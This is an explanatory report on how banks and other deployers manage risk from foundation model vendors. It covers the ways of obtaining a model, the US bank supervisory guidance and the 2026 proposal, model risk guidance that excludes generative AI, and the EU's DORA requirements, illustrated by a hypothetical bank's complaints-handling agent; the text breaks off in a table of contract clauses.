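# Third-party risk management for organizations that rely on foundation model vendors

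## Who supplies the model, and who answers for it

Third-party risk management is the practice of assessing, contracting with, monitoring and leaving outside suppliers so that their failures do not become the organization's own. Banks have long applied it to payroll companies, data centers and call centers. Banks, insurers, hospitals and many other organizations now have to apply it to artificial intelligence that other companies build.

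The AI in question is usually built on a foundation model, a large model that its developer has trained for general use and that can be used in many different products. The model provider is the company that develops the model and sells access to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The deployer is the organization that uses the model in its own work and answers for the result. Some deployers buy only text generation, but a growing number buy a vendor AI agent, a system in which a model takes actions, such as calling tools or changing records, as well as producing text. For example, a chatbot might draft a reply to a complaint, while an agent can look up the account, refund the fee and close the case.

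A hypothetical bank with operations in the US and the EU has bought an AI agent from a software company. The agent handles 40,000 customer complaints a month. The software company rents the agent's underlying model from a model provider and accesses it through a cloud platform. Every reply therefore depends on three outside companies, but the bank has a contract only with the software company.

### Four ways to get a model

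In the simplest arrangement, the deployer contracts directly with the model provider and sends requests to the model over the internet through a programming interface (an API). The provider keeps control of the service. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, allow the company to end the agreement for convenience on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. It can also suspend access, without liability, because of an attack on the service, a breach of its usage policy, a material rise in the cost of serving the customer, or a decision by one of its own vendors to cut it off. It can change the terms on 30 days' notice. A large customer may be able to negotiate something better than these standard terms.

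A vendor's model can become unavailable quickly. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it disabled both models for every customer in order to comply, and the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic disputed the grounds but complied, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). Access to Fable 5 was back by July 1, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. If the example bank's agent had run on Fable 5 alone, about 25,000 complaints would have built up over those 19 days. Anthropic's other models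 kept working throughout, so an agent that could switch to one of them would have had a much smaller backlog.

The second route goes through an intermediary, a cloud platform or software company between the deployer and the provider. On a cloud platform, who the customer contracts with depends on the platform and sometimes on the individual model. On Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), customers buy Claude models from Anthropic and accept Anthropic's terms, but they buy Alibaba's Qwen models from AWS, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS runs the Claude service on Bedrock, and Google runs it on its own Vertex AI platform. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, Microsoft supplies the login, billing and data centers, but Anthropic operates the model and makes the service-level commitment.

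A deployer that gets a model through a cloud provider can owe duties to both the provider and the model's developer. Under Microsoft's *Model specific terms*, the developers xAI and Meta can enforce their own conditions against customers, even for Llama models that Microsoft itself sells. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company designate "Covered Models", whose inputs and outputs it may keep and review for safety even when the customer uses them through a cloud provider. That right overrides any earlier promise not to retain data.

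The provider can also withdraw a model from the platform, and the platform can retire it on its own schedule. For models launched since September 7, 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of either six months or 45 days before retirement, depending on the model. After retirement, requests to the model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider, and AWS does not automatically move customers to a successor. AWS's retirement dates may differ from the provider's, though OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's schedule even on Bedrock.

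The third route, which the example bank took, is the easiest to take by accident. The model comes inside another company's software, and the deployer has a contract only with the software company. Risk managers call a direct supplier a third party and a supplier's supplier, with which they have no contract, a fourth party. A provider can change from one to the other, as Anthropic did in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Microsoft's office software. Customers who wanted Anthropic's models in Copilot once had to accept Anthropic's separate commercial terms. On January 7, 2026, Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf, and the separate terms no longer applied. The new setting was on by default for most commercial customers and off in the UK, the EU and its EFTA neighbors. A firm with offices on both sides of the Atlantic could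 therefore have gained a new fourth party in one place and not the other without changing any settings.

In the fourth route, the deployer downloads the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and runs them on hardware it controls. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are available this way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such models "open-weight" and reserves "open source" for software whose license places few requirements on users. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) contrasts Llama 3.1, released under Meta's own license, with DeepSeek-R1, released under the permissive MIT license.

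*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats it as a danger that once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor use, revoke access, update safeguards or discontinue the model. For a hospital or bank worried about continuity, the same loss of control is the main attraction, because nobody can switch off its copy. But without a managed service, the deployer has to run, secure and monitor the model itself, and if it rents the computers, it depends on a cloud supplier again. It also can't count on upgrades. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that a developer may make its next release proprietary or attach stricter terms, which leaves an organization that depends on successive releases at a "dead end".

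| Route | Who the deployer has a contract with | Who can change or switch off the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct from the model provider | The provider | The provider |
| Through a cloud platform | The cloud company, the provider or both | The provider and the cloud company |
| Inside another company's software | The software company only | The software company, plus the provider and any cloud beneath it |
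| Downloaded weights, run in-house | No service contract; a license from the developer | The deployer, for the copy it holds |

A deployer's counterparties depend on how it obtains a model. For example, it deals with different parties when it downloads Qwen's weights, rents Qwen from Alibaba's cloud or buys it from AWS.

### Outsourcing the work and keeping the responsibility

Third-party risk management organizes the handling of suppliers into a cycle. US banks use the five-stage version in the Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships (the 2023 guidance), which the OCC (2023), a federal bank regulator, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In planning, a bank that wants to outsource its payroll works out why, what could go wrong and what it would do if the supplier failed. In due diligence, it checks whether a particular payroll company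 can do the job safely and lawfully. It then negotiates a contract, monitors the company's work for as long as the contract lasts, and finally terminates the relationship, moving the work to another supplier or taking it back. The effort should match the risk, so a bank can investigate the firm that waters its office plants less thoroughly than the firm that runs its payments.

Regulators say that at all five stages, a bank's use of third parties "does not diminish its responsibility" to operate safely and obey the law. The bank must meet the same standard as if its own staff did the work. If the example bank's agent wrongly rejects a valid complaint, the regulator will hold the bank responsible. The bank may then have a claim against the software company, but that is a private matter between the two. In September 2026, the agencies put a replacement for the guidance out for comment (the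 2026 proposal). It would keep this principle, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

Providers' contracts also place responsibility on the customer. Anthropic's standard terms, for example, make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit its purpose, including whether a human should review them first. The regulator and the supplier therefore both hold the deployer responsible, although it knows the least about how the model works. The opinion piece *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* (McKenzie, 2026) describes banks as accountable for systems that they did not design and cannot see into.

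How far down the supply chain this responsibility reaches is disputed. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), four US trade groups want regulators to confirm that a bank must supervise only the companies it has contracts with. The bank would check that each of those companies manages its subcontractors well, but would not supervise the subcontractors itself. That limit is sensible for a payroll company's printer, but it fits the example bank's agent badly, because the fourth party there supplies the model that reads the complaint and decides what to do about it. The trade groups acknowledge that the 2023 guidance may call for closer monitoring where a subcontractor is integral to the service.

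Customers can't inspect every supplier in person, so suppliers hire an independent auditor to examine their controls, then share the resulting assurance report with many customers. Technology companies commonly use a SOC 2 report, which can cover who may access the supplier's systems, how staff approve changes and how the company protects data. That is most of what a customer wants to know about a payroll or hosting company, but it leaves out a large part of what matters for a model provider, which can have excellent controls over its servers and still sell a model that misreads complaints.

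### How a model provider differs from a payroll company

A payroll company's work is easy to check because the same hours and tax code always produce the same net pay, and a clerk with a calculator can find a mistake. A language model usually picks each piece of its text at random from a set of likely candidates, so it can give two different replies to the same complaint. A deployer can measure how often the model goes wrong but cannot establish that it never will. Suppose the example bank tests the agent on 300 past complaints and finds no serious error. A model that erred 1% of the time would pass that test about one time in twenty, so the bank can be roughly 95% confident that the true rate is under 1%. With 40,000 complaints a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 400 mishandled complaints a month.

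That estimate also goes out of date quickly, because it applies to one version of the model, and providers release new versions every few months and retire the old ones. Where the notice period is 45 days, the bank has about six weeks to choose a successor, repeat its tests and switch. Manoles (2026) points out in *Managing AI models' opacity and risk management challenges* that a provider might also update a model without notice, so that a system that worked last month behaves differently today even though the customer changed nothing.

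The training data, architecture and parameters of a commercial model are proprietary, as Manoles notes, so the customer has to judge the system from outside. A cloud host also keeps secrets, but the software it runs belongs to the customer, who can examine it. The Consumer Bankers Association and its partners observe that even a vendor acting in good faith may be unable to supply the development information that bank guidance envisages, because modern AI systems are opaque. A contract can require a provider to hand over documents, but it cannot give the provider a better understanding of its own model. Downloaded weights help only partly, because they often come without the training data or recipe, and the parameters do not explain why the model wrote what it wrote.

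The last difference is bargaining power, where the trade groups make their strongest claim. They argue that nearly all US financial institutions rely on a handful of cloud companies and a small group of foundation model developers, and so "cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere". These groups represent banks and want examiners to go easier on them, so their claim should be discounted somewhat. It is more convincing for tasks that only one or two models can do than for ordinary work, much of which firms could move to another developer. Bedrock alone offers models from several developers, and drafting replies to complaints probably does not require the best model. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes that financial firms score models on each capability they need and name a substitute from a different provider in advance, which would make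 little sense if there were no substitutes.

A community bank may have five possible providers and still have no influence over any of them, because each offers it the same standard terms it offers everyone else. In a 2025 request for information that counted AI among banks' essential outside services, OCC officials raised a similar concern that many community banks lose negotiating power as such markets consolidate and may end up with burdensome contracts. Buyers of cloud hosting have much the same complaint, but it is new for buyers to have so little influence over a supplier whose product also varies, changes often and is hard to inspect.

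### Why finance has most of the rules

Bank failures can hurt people who never dealt with the bank, so governments have long supervised banks closely. Examiners review how banks manage their suppliers, and more than 4,000 US banking organizations are subject to such expectations. The Bank Service Company Act also lets US agencies examine some of those suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes further by making many of the same ideas binding law for financial firms, including insurers. Singapore's regulator has its own guidelines. This supervision has produced a record of rules, contract clauses and complaints about suppliers, and few other sectors have a comparable one. It has also made regulators alert to concentration risk, the danger that many firms fail together because they depend on the same supplier.

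Most of the method also applies outside finance. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patient notes, a university, a law firm or a city government can list where it depends on AI, rank those dependences by the harm a failure would do, collect evidence, negotiate, monitor and plan how to stop using a vendor. But these organizations lack the leverage that regulation gives banks. Banks told the trade groups that citing specific passages of the 2023 guidance helps them get information from reluctant suppliers, including AI companies, and they feared losing that help if regulators shortened the text. Other organizations can still ask a provider for the documents and contract terms it has already prepared for banks, and they may well get them.

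Regulators have written at length about what a deployer should ask its suppliers for, but model providers and any intermediaries selling access to their models decide most of what the deployer receives. Which audit rights, exit terms and disclosures can a deployer actually get?

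## What US bank regulators expect

US bank regulators have not written a rule for banks that use vendors' foundation models. They rely mainly on the 2023 guidance, which covers all types of suppliers, and in September 2026 they proposed to replace it with a less detailed text. In April 2026 they also revised their guidance on statistical models. The revised guidance has a section on vendor models, but a footnote excludes generative AI.

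### The 2023 guidance

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) replaced separate documents that the three agencies had issued between 2008 and 2020. The agencies write that supervisory guidance "does not have the force and effect of law" and imposes no new requirements, so an examiner can't penalize a bank just for skipping one of its steps. But the underlying laws still require a bank to operate safely and treat its customers lawfully, and an examiner who finds that nobody was monitoring an important supplier may decide that the bank is failing to do so.

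On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC finalized a rule on "unsafe or unsound" practices and on matters requiring attention, the formal criticisms that examiners tell a bank's management to fix. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes the rule as a higher bar for both. A bank with thin documentation on a model provider is therefore probably less likely to receive a formal criticism now than it was in 2023.

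The guidance defines third-party relationships broadly, as "business arrangements". Some commenters on the 2021 draft asked the agencies to count only continuing relationships or those with a written contract, but the agencies kept the broader term. A bank's marketing team that pays for a chatbot by credit card has therefore probably created a third-party relationship that belongs in the bank's inventory.

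The agencies expect banks to take the most care with suppliers that support higher-risk work, including "critical activities". An activity may be critical if a supplier's failure would expose the bank to significant risk, or if the activity has a significant impact on customers or on the bank's finances or operations. Each bank draws up its own list. The example bank would find it hard to justify leaving its complaints agent off, since the agent handles 40,000 complaints a month and can refund money. Because the bank rates the activity rather than the technology, an assistant that drafts meeting notes could stay off the list even if it ran on the same model.

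Some of the questions the agencies suggest for the planning stage closely fit the example bank: how the supplier would handle customer complaints, whether it uses subcontractors, and whether the bank has enough skilled staff to oversee the work. The staffing question is difficult for a bank that bought an agent to reduce its number of complaint handlers. If the activity is critical, managers may take the plan to the board.

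The agencies cover due diligence at the greatest length, listing more than a dozen subjects, from the supplier's finances and key personnel to its physical security. They warn that past experience with a supplier is no substitute for investigating it, so a bank that has bought office software from a company for ten years should still look into the same company's AI agent. They also mention end-of-life problems in the technology a supplier uses, which for an AI agent should include the model it runs on. Nearly all the subjects concern the company more than its product. Model accuracy, such as how often a model misreads a complaint, is covered only by the general aim of finding out whether the supplier can perform the activity as expected.

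At the contract stage, the agencies suggest terms to negotiate, including a right to audit. They recognize that a bank may have little bargaining power, in which case it has to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk. The next stages are monitoring and termination, and the agencies expect more monitoring for critical activities.

### When a supplier will not share information

For a buyer of AI, the most useful passage is in the part on due diligence, where the agencies accept that a bank sometimes can't get the information it wants. The supplier may be too new to have a track record, may not allow visits, or may be unwilling or not permitted to share what the bank asks for. In these cases, the agencies ask the bank to identify and document the gap, understand the risks it creates and consider how to reduce them. The bank might use a different supplier, but it could also look for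 other evidence or add controls or monitoring.

Suppose the example bank asks the software company what data the model provider used to train the agent's model, how the provider tested it on financial complaints, and when the model will next change. The software company sends the provider's public documentation, which doesn't fully answer any of these questions, and an assurance report on the security of the provider's servers.

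The bank now has to write down what it doesn't know, and it would be better to record gaps it can test. For example, a note that the bank doesn't know whether the model takes a complaint less seriously when the customer writes poor English is more useful than a note that the vendor "declined to provide training data". To find out, the bank could take 500 old complaints, rewrite each one in poor English without changing the facts, run both versions through the agent and compare the refunds. The test is cheap and would probably tell the bank more than a list of training data would.

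Testing in advance can't protect the bank against a later change of model, so the bank also needs controls for that. It could rerun its tests every week or have a person approve every rejection. If the agent rejects a tenth of complaints, staff would have to review 4,000 rejections a month. At ten minutes each, that would take about 670 hours, the work of roughly four full-time employees. The bank can weigh that cost against what the agent saves.

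The agencies' suggestion to use a different supplier works well when one payroll company is secretive and another is open. It works less well for foundation models, because commercial developers mostly keep the same things secret, so a bank that switches may still lack the information it needs. Switching makes more sense when the problem is one where providers differ, such as how much notice they give before retiring a model.

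Banks can also share the work of assessing vendors through an industry body or a consortium, subject to antitrust law. Each bank still has to check that the shared findings fit its own use, and it has to manage the assessing body as another third party. Shared assessments should suit foundation models, since a few providers serve many banks and those banks have much the same questions.

A weakness of the passage is that it sets no minimum for what a bank should know about a supplier before buying from it. A bank could list a dozen gaps, add a token control and carry on unless an examiner objected. The agencies also place no duty on the supplier, so a provider that discloses very little loses nothing unless its customers leave.

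### The 2026 proposal

On September 11, 2026, the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, proposed new guidance. They plan to rescind the 2023 guidance once the new guidance is final, and it remains in effect until then. Morrison Foerster quotes them as wanting to "move away from overly broad, process-driven approaches". The agencies have extended the comment deadline from November 16 to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026), but many summaries still give the earlier date.

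When the 2023 guidance came out, Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor, said she "cannot support" it, according to Reg Report's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023). She pointed out that the Fed's earlier guidance had come with tools to help banks apply it. Bowman became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025.

The proposal has four components. A bank identifies and assesses its risks, oversees them in proportion to their significance, decides which remaining risks to accept, and sets up suitable governance. The component on accepting risk would allow what some commenters requested in 2021, when they asked the agencies to let a bank explicitly accept the risk of a relationship if it could not complete full due diligence.

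| | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Five stages, with long lists of things to consider | Four components, without the lists for contracts and monitoring |
| Where to take most care | Higher-risk work, including "critical activities" | "Higher-risk" relationships, by size and likelihood of harm |
| Inventory | Every third-party relationship | "May be useful"; a bank can leave out limited-risk suppliers |
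| Missing information | Document the gap and consider how to reduce the risk | The bank may decide that other factors make up for it |
| Examiners' attitude | Effort should match the risk | The same, with weight given to the bank's "reasonable judgment" |
| Who answers for the result | The bank | The bank |
| Legal force | None | None |

Under the changed test, as Morrison Foerster describes it, a relationship would be higher-risk if its disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law, or if a disruption is reasonably likely and could materially harm the bank's finances. The firm expects that many relationships banks now treat as critical may still qualify. The example bank's AI agent probably would too. Federal rules generally give a bank ten business days to investigate a customer's report of an unauthorized electronic transfer, or longer if it provisionally refunds the money. If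 the bank had no fallback, an outage as long as the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 could make it miss that deadline.

Other failures fit the new test less well. Under the 2023 guidance, a significant impact on customers is enough to make an activity critical. Under the proposal, an agent that confuses thousands of customers would count only if it also broke the law or seriously hurt the bank's finances. The definition also depends on disruption, which describes a data center outage, but a model that keeps running while it wrongly rejects 5% of complaints hasn't been disrupted in the ordinary sense. A bank could still rate that model as higher-risk, and should, but the agencies would do well to say so explicitly in the final text.

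The proposal is also more relaxed about missing information. The agencies acknowledge that some readers took the 2023 guidance as discouraging deals with newer companies. They now say that a bank may judge that other factors offset a supplier's short history, refusal to allow visits, or inability to share information. That is sensible for a small startup with a simple product, but it's less clear what would offset these gaps for a model provider. A famous name or a large balance sheet makes bankruptcy less likely, but it is not evidence of how the model handles complaints.

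Lighter inventories have a similar drawback. The proposal would let a bank decide not to track some suppliers in detail, such as clerical, legal and audit services. These suppliers are among the most likely to have recently added a model to their work, and a bank that stops listing them may not notice the change.

If the agencies deferred to a bank's judgment, the bank could more easily defend a decision to buy a model, provided it can show how it reached that decision. Departing from the guidance would not, on its own, be grounds for supervisory action. The bank would lose the detailed passages it can now cite to a reluctant vendor, but it can copy them into its own policy before the agencies withdraw them.

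### The gap for generative AI

Banks have used statistical models for decades to score loans and detect fraud, and regulators have separate guidance on the risk that these models are wrong or that staff misuse them. The agencies revised that guidance on April 17, 2026, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The agencies expect the revised guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is no more binding than the 2023 guidance.

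The guidance's section on vendor products describes the situation of a foundation model buyer fairly well. The agencies recognize that a vendor may withhold its model's code, data or methodology, but still consider it important for the bank to validate the model, using its own staff or outsiders. Sound practice includes learning about the model's design, development data and performance, comparing its results with actual outcomes, and documenting any customization. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance's scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." For anything the guidance doesn't cover, the agencies leave the bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management.

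Suppose the example bank also buys a conventional model that estimates how likely each complaining customer is to close their account. Somewhat oddly, SR 26-2 covers that model, which only produces a number, but not the agent, which can refund money and close the case. The bank can't fall back on the previous model risk guidance, from 2011, because the agencies withdrew it when they issued SR 26-2.

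A bank can still follow parts of SR 26-2 voluntarily, and some of them apply easily to foundation models. For instance, when a model's theory is hard to assess, the agencies suggest comparing the model with others. The example bank could run the same complaints through several foundation models, but it would have far more trouble learning about the data used to develop them.

The OCC (2026) said when it announced the revision that the three agencies planned to publish a request for information "in the near future", covering banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. More than seven months later, the request does not seem to have appeared. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to December 2, includes no such request, although it skips two numbers and doesn't cover the other agencies. The list is also useful for checking any bulletin that a vendor cites in its marketing.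 The actual bulletins on these subjects are 2026-13 on model risk, 2026-46 with the 2026 proposal, 2026-54 on examining AI and 2026-57 extending the comment period.

Bulletin 2026-54 partly fills the gap by giving OCC examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", the federal government's term since fall 2026 for artificial intelligence (OCC, 2026). The framework mainly addresses the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC suggests that banks may rate risk by the consequences of a failure, how much authority they have given the system and how closely people oversee it. It notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. By that standard, the example bank's agent became much riskier when it gained the power to issue refunds.

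Vendor risk is one of the OCC framework's sixteen components. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that a bank may adapt how often and how independently it tests a system when it relies on a third party's model or one that changes continuously. The OCC imposes no requirements here either. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. But examiners may well use it, so a bank's AI team should read it.

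State regulators moved a little earlier. They supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A small bank with no AI specialists could use the same material to decide what to ask its vendors.

### The dispute over new rules

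By June 2026, examiners were applying their existing tools for model risk, outside vendors and consumer protection to AI rather than waiting for AI rules, Quartz (2026) reported. They were asking whether AI tools used data without authorization, and whether a bank could cut ties with a vendor whose system had been compromised. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six unnamed people who described growing efforts by banking regulators to contain AI risks.

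Patrick Harker, who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have tools they can use now to make sure AI systems operate safely. The case for relying on existing tools is fairly strong for the bank's own conduct, because the 2023 guidance already covers any supplier and a detailed rule about agents written in early 2025 would look dated by now. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance but insists that banks still have to deal with the risks.

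The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that SR 26-2 leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI by themselves. It cites a report from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. There can't have been many such suits in 2021, so the percentage means little. The piece also notes that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover, so a bank that misjudges what counts as adequate control may have to pay for the mistake itself.

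The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a May report from four trade groups, criticizes inconsistent examinations and calls for the agencies to keep the 2023 guidance robust but apply it better. Four months later the agencies proposed to cut the detail and defer more to banks. Banks will welcome the deference, but a vaguer text seems unlikely to make examinations more consistent, since two examiners can easily disagree about what "reasonable judgment" means.

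The groups also describe a shift from validating a system before use to managing its risks in real time. This suits a product that changes every few months, but a bank that relies on monitoring will often learn about an error from customers the error has already harmed. The example bank would be wise to keep both the test before launch and the checks afterward.

The FDIC is also working with banking and fintech trade groups on a standards body that would help certify whether banks' vendors meet regulators' guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). The 2026 proposal would let banks draw on such arrangements. Certification could save small banks a great deal of work if the large model providers applied for it, but they might not, since they have many customers outside banking.

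Regulators can also put pressure on suppliers. On the same day as the 2026 proposal, they moved to increase oversight of core providers, the companies that run the basic account systems of many small banks. In the regulators' view, these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). Banks make similar complaints about model providers, but the OCC's list of bulletins includes no equivalent measure for them.

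Federal banking agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, and state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). The best argument for a statute is that existing guidance puts nearly all the work on the bank, which often can't see inside the model, while a statute could require the provider to disclose what it knows. But a statute would be slow to pass and hard to update, and it might lock in requirements that make no sense for the next generation of systems. The EU has already taken the statutory route with DORA, though it did not write that law with foundation models in mind.

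## What the EU's DORA rules require

DORA sets out how financial firms must manage their information and communication technology (ICT), including technology bought from outside companies. The EU adopted it on December 14, 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it has applied since January 17, 2025. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, list cloud computing, software, data analytics and data centers as examples of what it covers. Banks now have to work out how its articles apply to foundation models.

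### A binding law

DORA is an EU regulation, so it binds firms in every member state without separate national versions. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, repealed some of its own IT requirements once DORA applied, according to *BAIT / DORA Supervisory requirements for IT and digital operational resilience* from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The Bundesbank counts 14 further regulations, delegated acts and guidelines that supplement DORA.

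Article 2 of DORA, in the official text on EUR-Lex, covers 20 types of financial firm, including banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and credit rating agencies. It leaves out some small ones, such as small and medium-sized insurance brokers. DORA does not cover hospitals, universities or city governments. If the example bank serves its EU customers through a subsidiary licensed in Ireland, DORA covers the subsidiary, while the US parent follows the 2023 US guidance. If both use the same complaints agent, the group should probably negotiate one contract that meets DORA's requirements, since the US guidance suggests many of the same terms.

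An EU bank that signs an ICT contract without a required clause has broken the law, even if no harm results, whereas a US bank that skips a step in the 2023 guidance has not. Article 50 requires member states to let supervisors demand documents, inspect premises, order a firm to stop a practice, impose financial measures and name the firm publicly. Supervisors can also act against board members whom national law holds responsible. The amount of any fine depends on national law.

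Article 46 names a supervisor for each type of financial firm but none for an ordinary ICT supplier. A model provider that refuses a required clause therefore faces little risk under DORA itself, unless EU authorities have designated it a critical provider and placed it under direct oversight. It may still lose the customer, because an EU bank can't lawfully sign without the clause. This gives an EU bank a better argument than a US bank has, because the provider knows a US bank can decide to accept the risk.

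Supervisors have to publish final penalties on their websites, usually with the firm's name, so a bank's lawyers can see from those decisions how supervisors interpret the clauses. In their autumn 2026 update, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities named external dependencies and emerging technologies among the main vulnerabilities of the EU financial system (EBA, *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit*, 2026). That warning is about the system as a whole, so it doesn't help a bank judge whether its own contracts are adequate.

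### Is access to a model an ICT service?

DORA's supplier rules apply only to "ICT services". Article 3 defines these as "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" to one or more users "on an ongoing basis". The definition includes hardware provided as a service but excludes traditional analog telephone lines. Recital 35 says the term should be interpreted broadly.

Access to a model through an API seems to meet every part of the definition, because the example bank's agent continually sends text to the provider's computers and gets text back. A one-time job seems less likely to qualify. If a consulting firm ran a model once over ten years of old complaints and delivered a report, the bank would have bought a report rather than an ongoing service. Downloaded weights probably don't qualify either, because the developer does nothing for the bank after the download. But if the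 bank rents computers from a cloud company to run those weights, the rental is an ICT service.

Guidance from Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, strongly suggests that companies supplying AI systems to financial firms count as ICT third-party service providers under DORA. BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), a guide to ICT risks when financial firms use AI, treats the model itself as an ICT asset, specifically software. The guide also refers to "ICT third-party service providers" from which firms obtain AI systems, and DORA defines such a provider as a company that provides ICT services. A case study on AI assistants discusses a language model that a firm reaches through an API or through an assistant in standard office software, possibly without the user knowing. BaFin sees the main risk in this arrangement as data leaving the firm's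 own cloud environment and flowing to the model's supplier.

BaFin describes the guide as voluntary help, not a binding interpretation of DORA, and says it defines no supervisory expectations. Some summaries make it sound stricter. *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI*, by the law firm Jones Day, calls the guidance non-binding but also reports that firms must fully embed AI systems in their ICT governance. A bank could in theory argue that API access isn't an ICT service, but it would gain little and would have to defend the argument to a supervisor after an outage.

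BaFin's guide also leaves out a model's mathematical method, the data behind it, and how the developer built and validated it. It describes hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models sometimes produce, as a problem without direct relevance to ICT risk. On this reading, a bank can meet every ICT requirement and still use a model that misreads complaints. DORA leaves some room for a wider reading, because its definition of digital operational resilience includes the quality of a firm's financial services as well as their continuity. Under either reading, the bank needs its own checks on accuracy.

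### When a function is critical or important

DORA requires much more in a contract when the service supports a "critical or important function". Under Article 3, a function qualifies if its disruption would "materially impair" the firm's financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its services. It also qualifies if its "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would materially impair the firm's compliance with its license conditions or with financial services law.

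The example bank's complaint handling probably qualifies because of the compliance test. EU payment rules generally give a bank 15 business days to answer a complaint about a payment. An outage as long as the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 would use up about 13 of them, leaving a bank without a fallback only about two to answer its oldest payment complaints.

Because DORA's test includes the word "defective", it covers a model that keeps running but makes errors serious enough to put the bank in breach of its legal duties, whereas the proposed US test is based on disruption. DORA doesn't define "materially", so each bank has to decide what it means, and its supervisor may disagree.

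The rating can also change after the contract is signed. An agent that only drafts replies for staff may not support a critical or important function, but one that decides complaints and pays refunds may well. When a function becomes critical or important, the bank has to tell its supervisor, and its contract needs the additional clauses. A bank that expects to give its agent more authority would be wise to negotiate those clauses before signing, when it has more bargaining power.

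### Before the bank signs

Under Article 28, as under the US guidance, a firm that uses outside ICT services remains "fully responsible" at all times for meeting its legal obligations. The board bears ultimate responsibility for managing ICT risk, and Article 5 requires its members to keep their knowledge of that risk up to date. Article 28 allows for proportionality, so a bank can put less effort into a tool that formats slides than into one that pays refunds.

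Article 28 lists five checks to make before signing any ICT contract. The bank must decide whether the service supports a critical or important function and check that it has met any supervisory conditions for the contract. It must assess all relevant risks, including concentration risk. It must investigate the supplier and make sure the supplier is suitable. It must also look for conflicts of interest. For example, if the software company charges the example bank for each complaint the agent closes, the company earns more when the agent closes cases quickly, even if it closes them unfairly.

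Under DORA, a bank may sign contracts only with ICT suppliers that meet appropriate information security standards. If a contract will support a critical or important function, the bank must also consider whether the supplier uses the most up-to-date and highest-quality standards, and it must tell its supervisor about the planned contract in good time. The bank must record every ICT contract in a register.

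For AI, BaFin also recommends that the risk assessment consider how sensitive the data is and whether it could leak, including to the cloud company itself. It recommends that the assessment cover changes to the AI system, such as retraining, even when the supplier makes all of them. The example bank would therefore ask how often the software company switches models and what it tests beforehand.

Article 28 has no counterpart to the US passage on suppliers that will not share information. It requires the bank to ensure that the supplier is suitable, so a bank that can't get the information it needs to judge this has a legal problem as well as a practical one.

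### The contract clauses

Article 30 requires the bank and its supplier to set out their rights and duties in one written document, in a durable format. This may cause some trouble with model providers, whose standard terms are often spread over several web pages that the providers can revise. The article also specifies what the contract must contain.

| Clause | What it is for | Required in |
|---|---|---|
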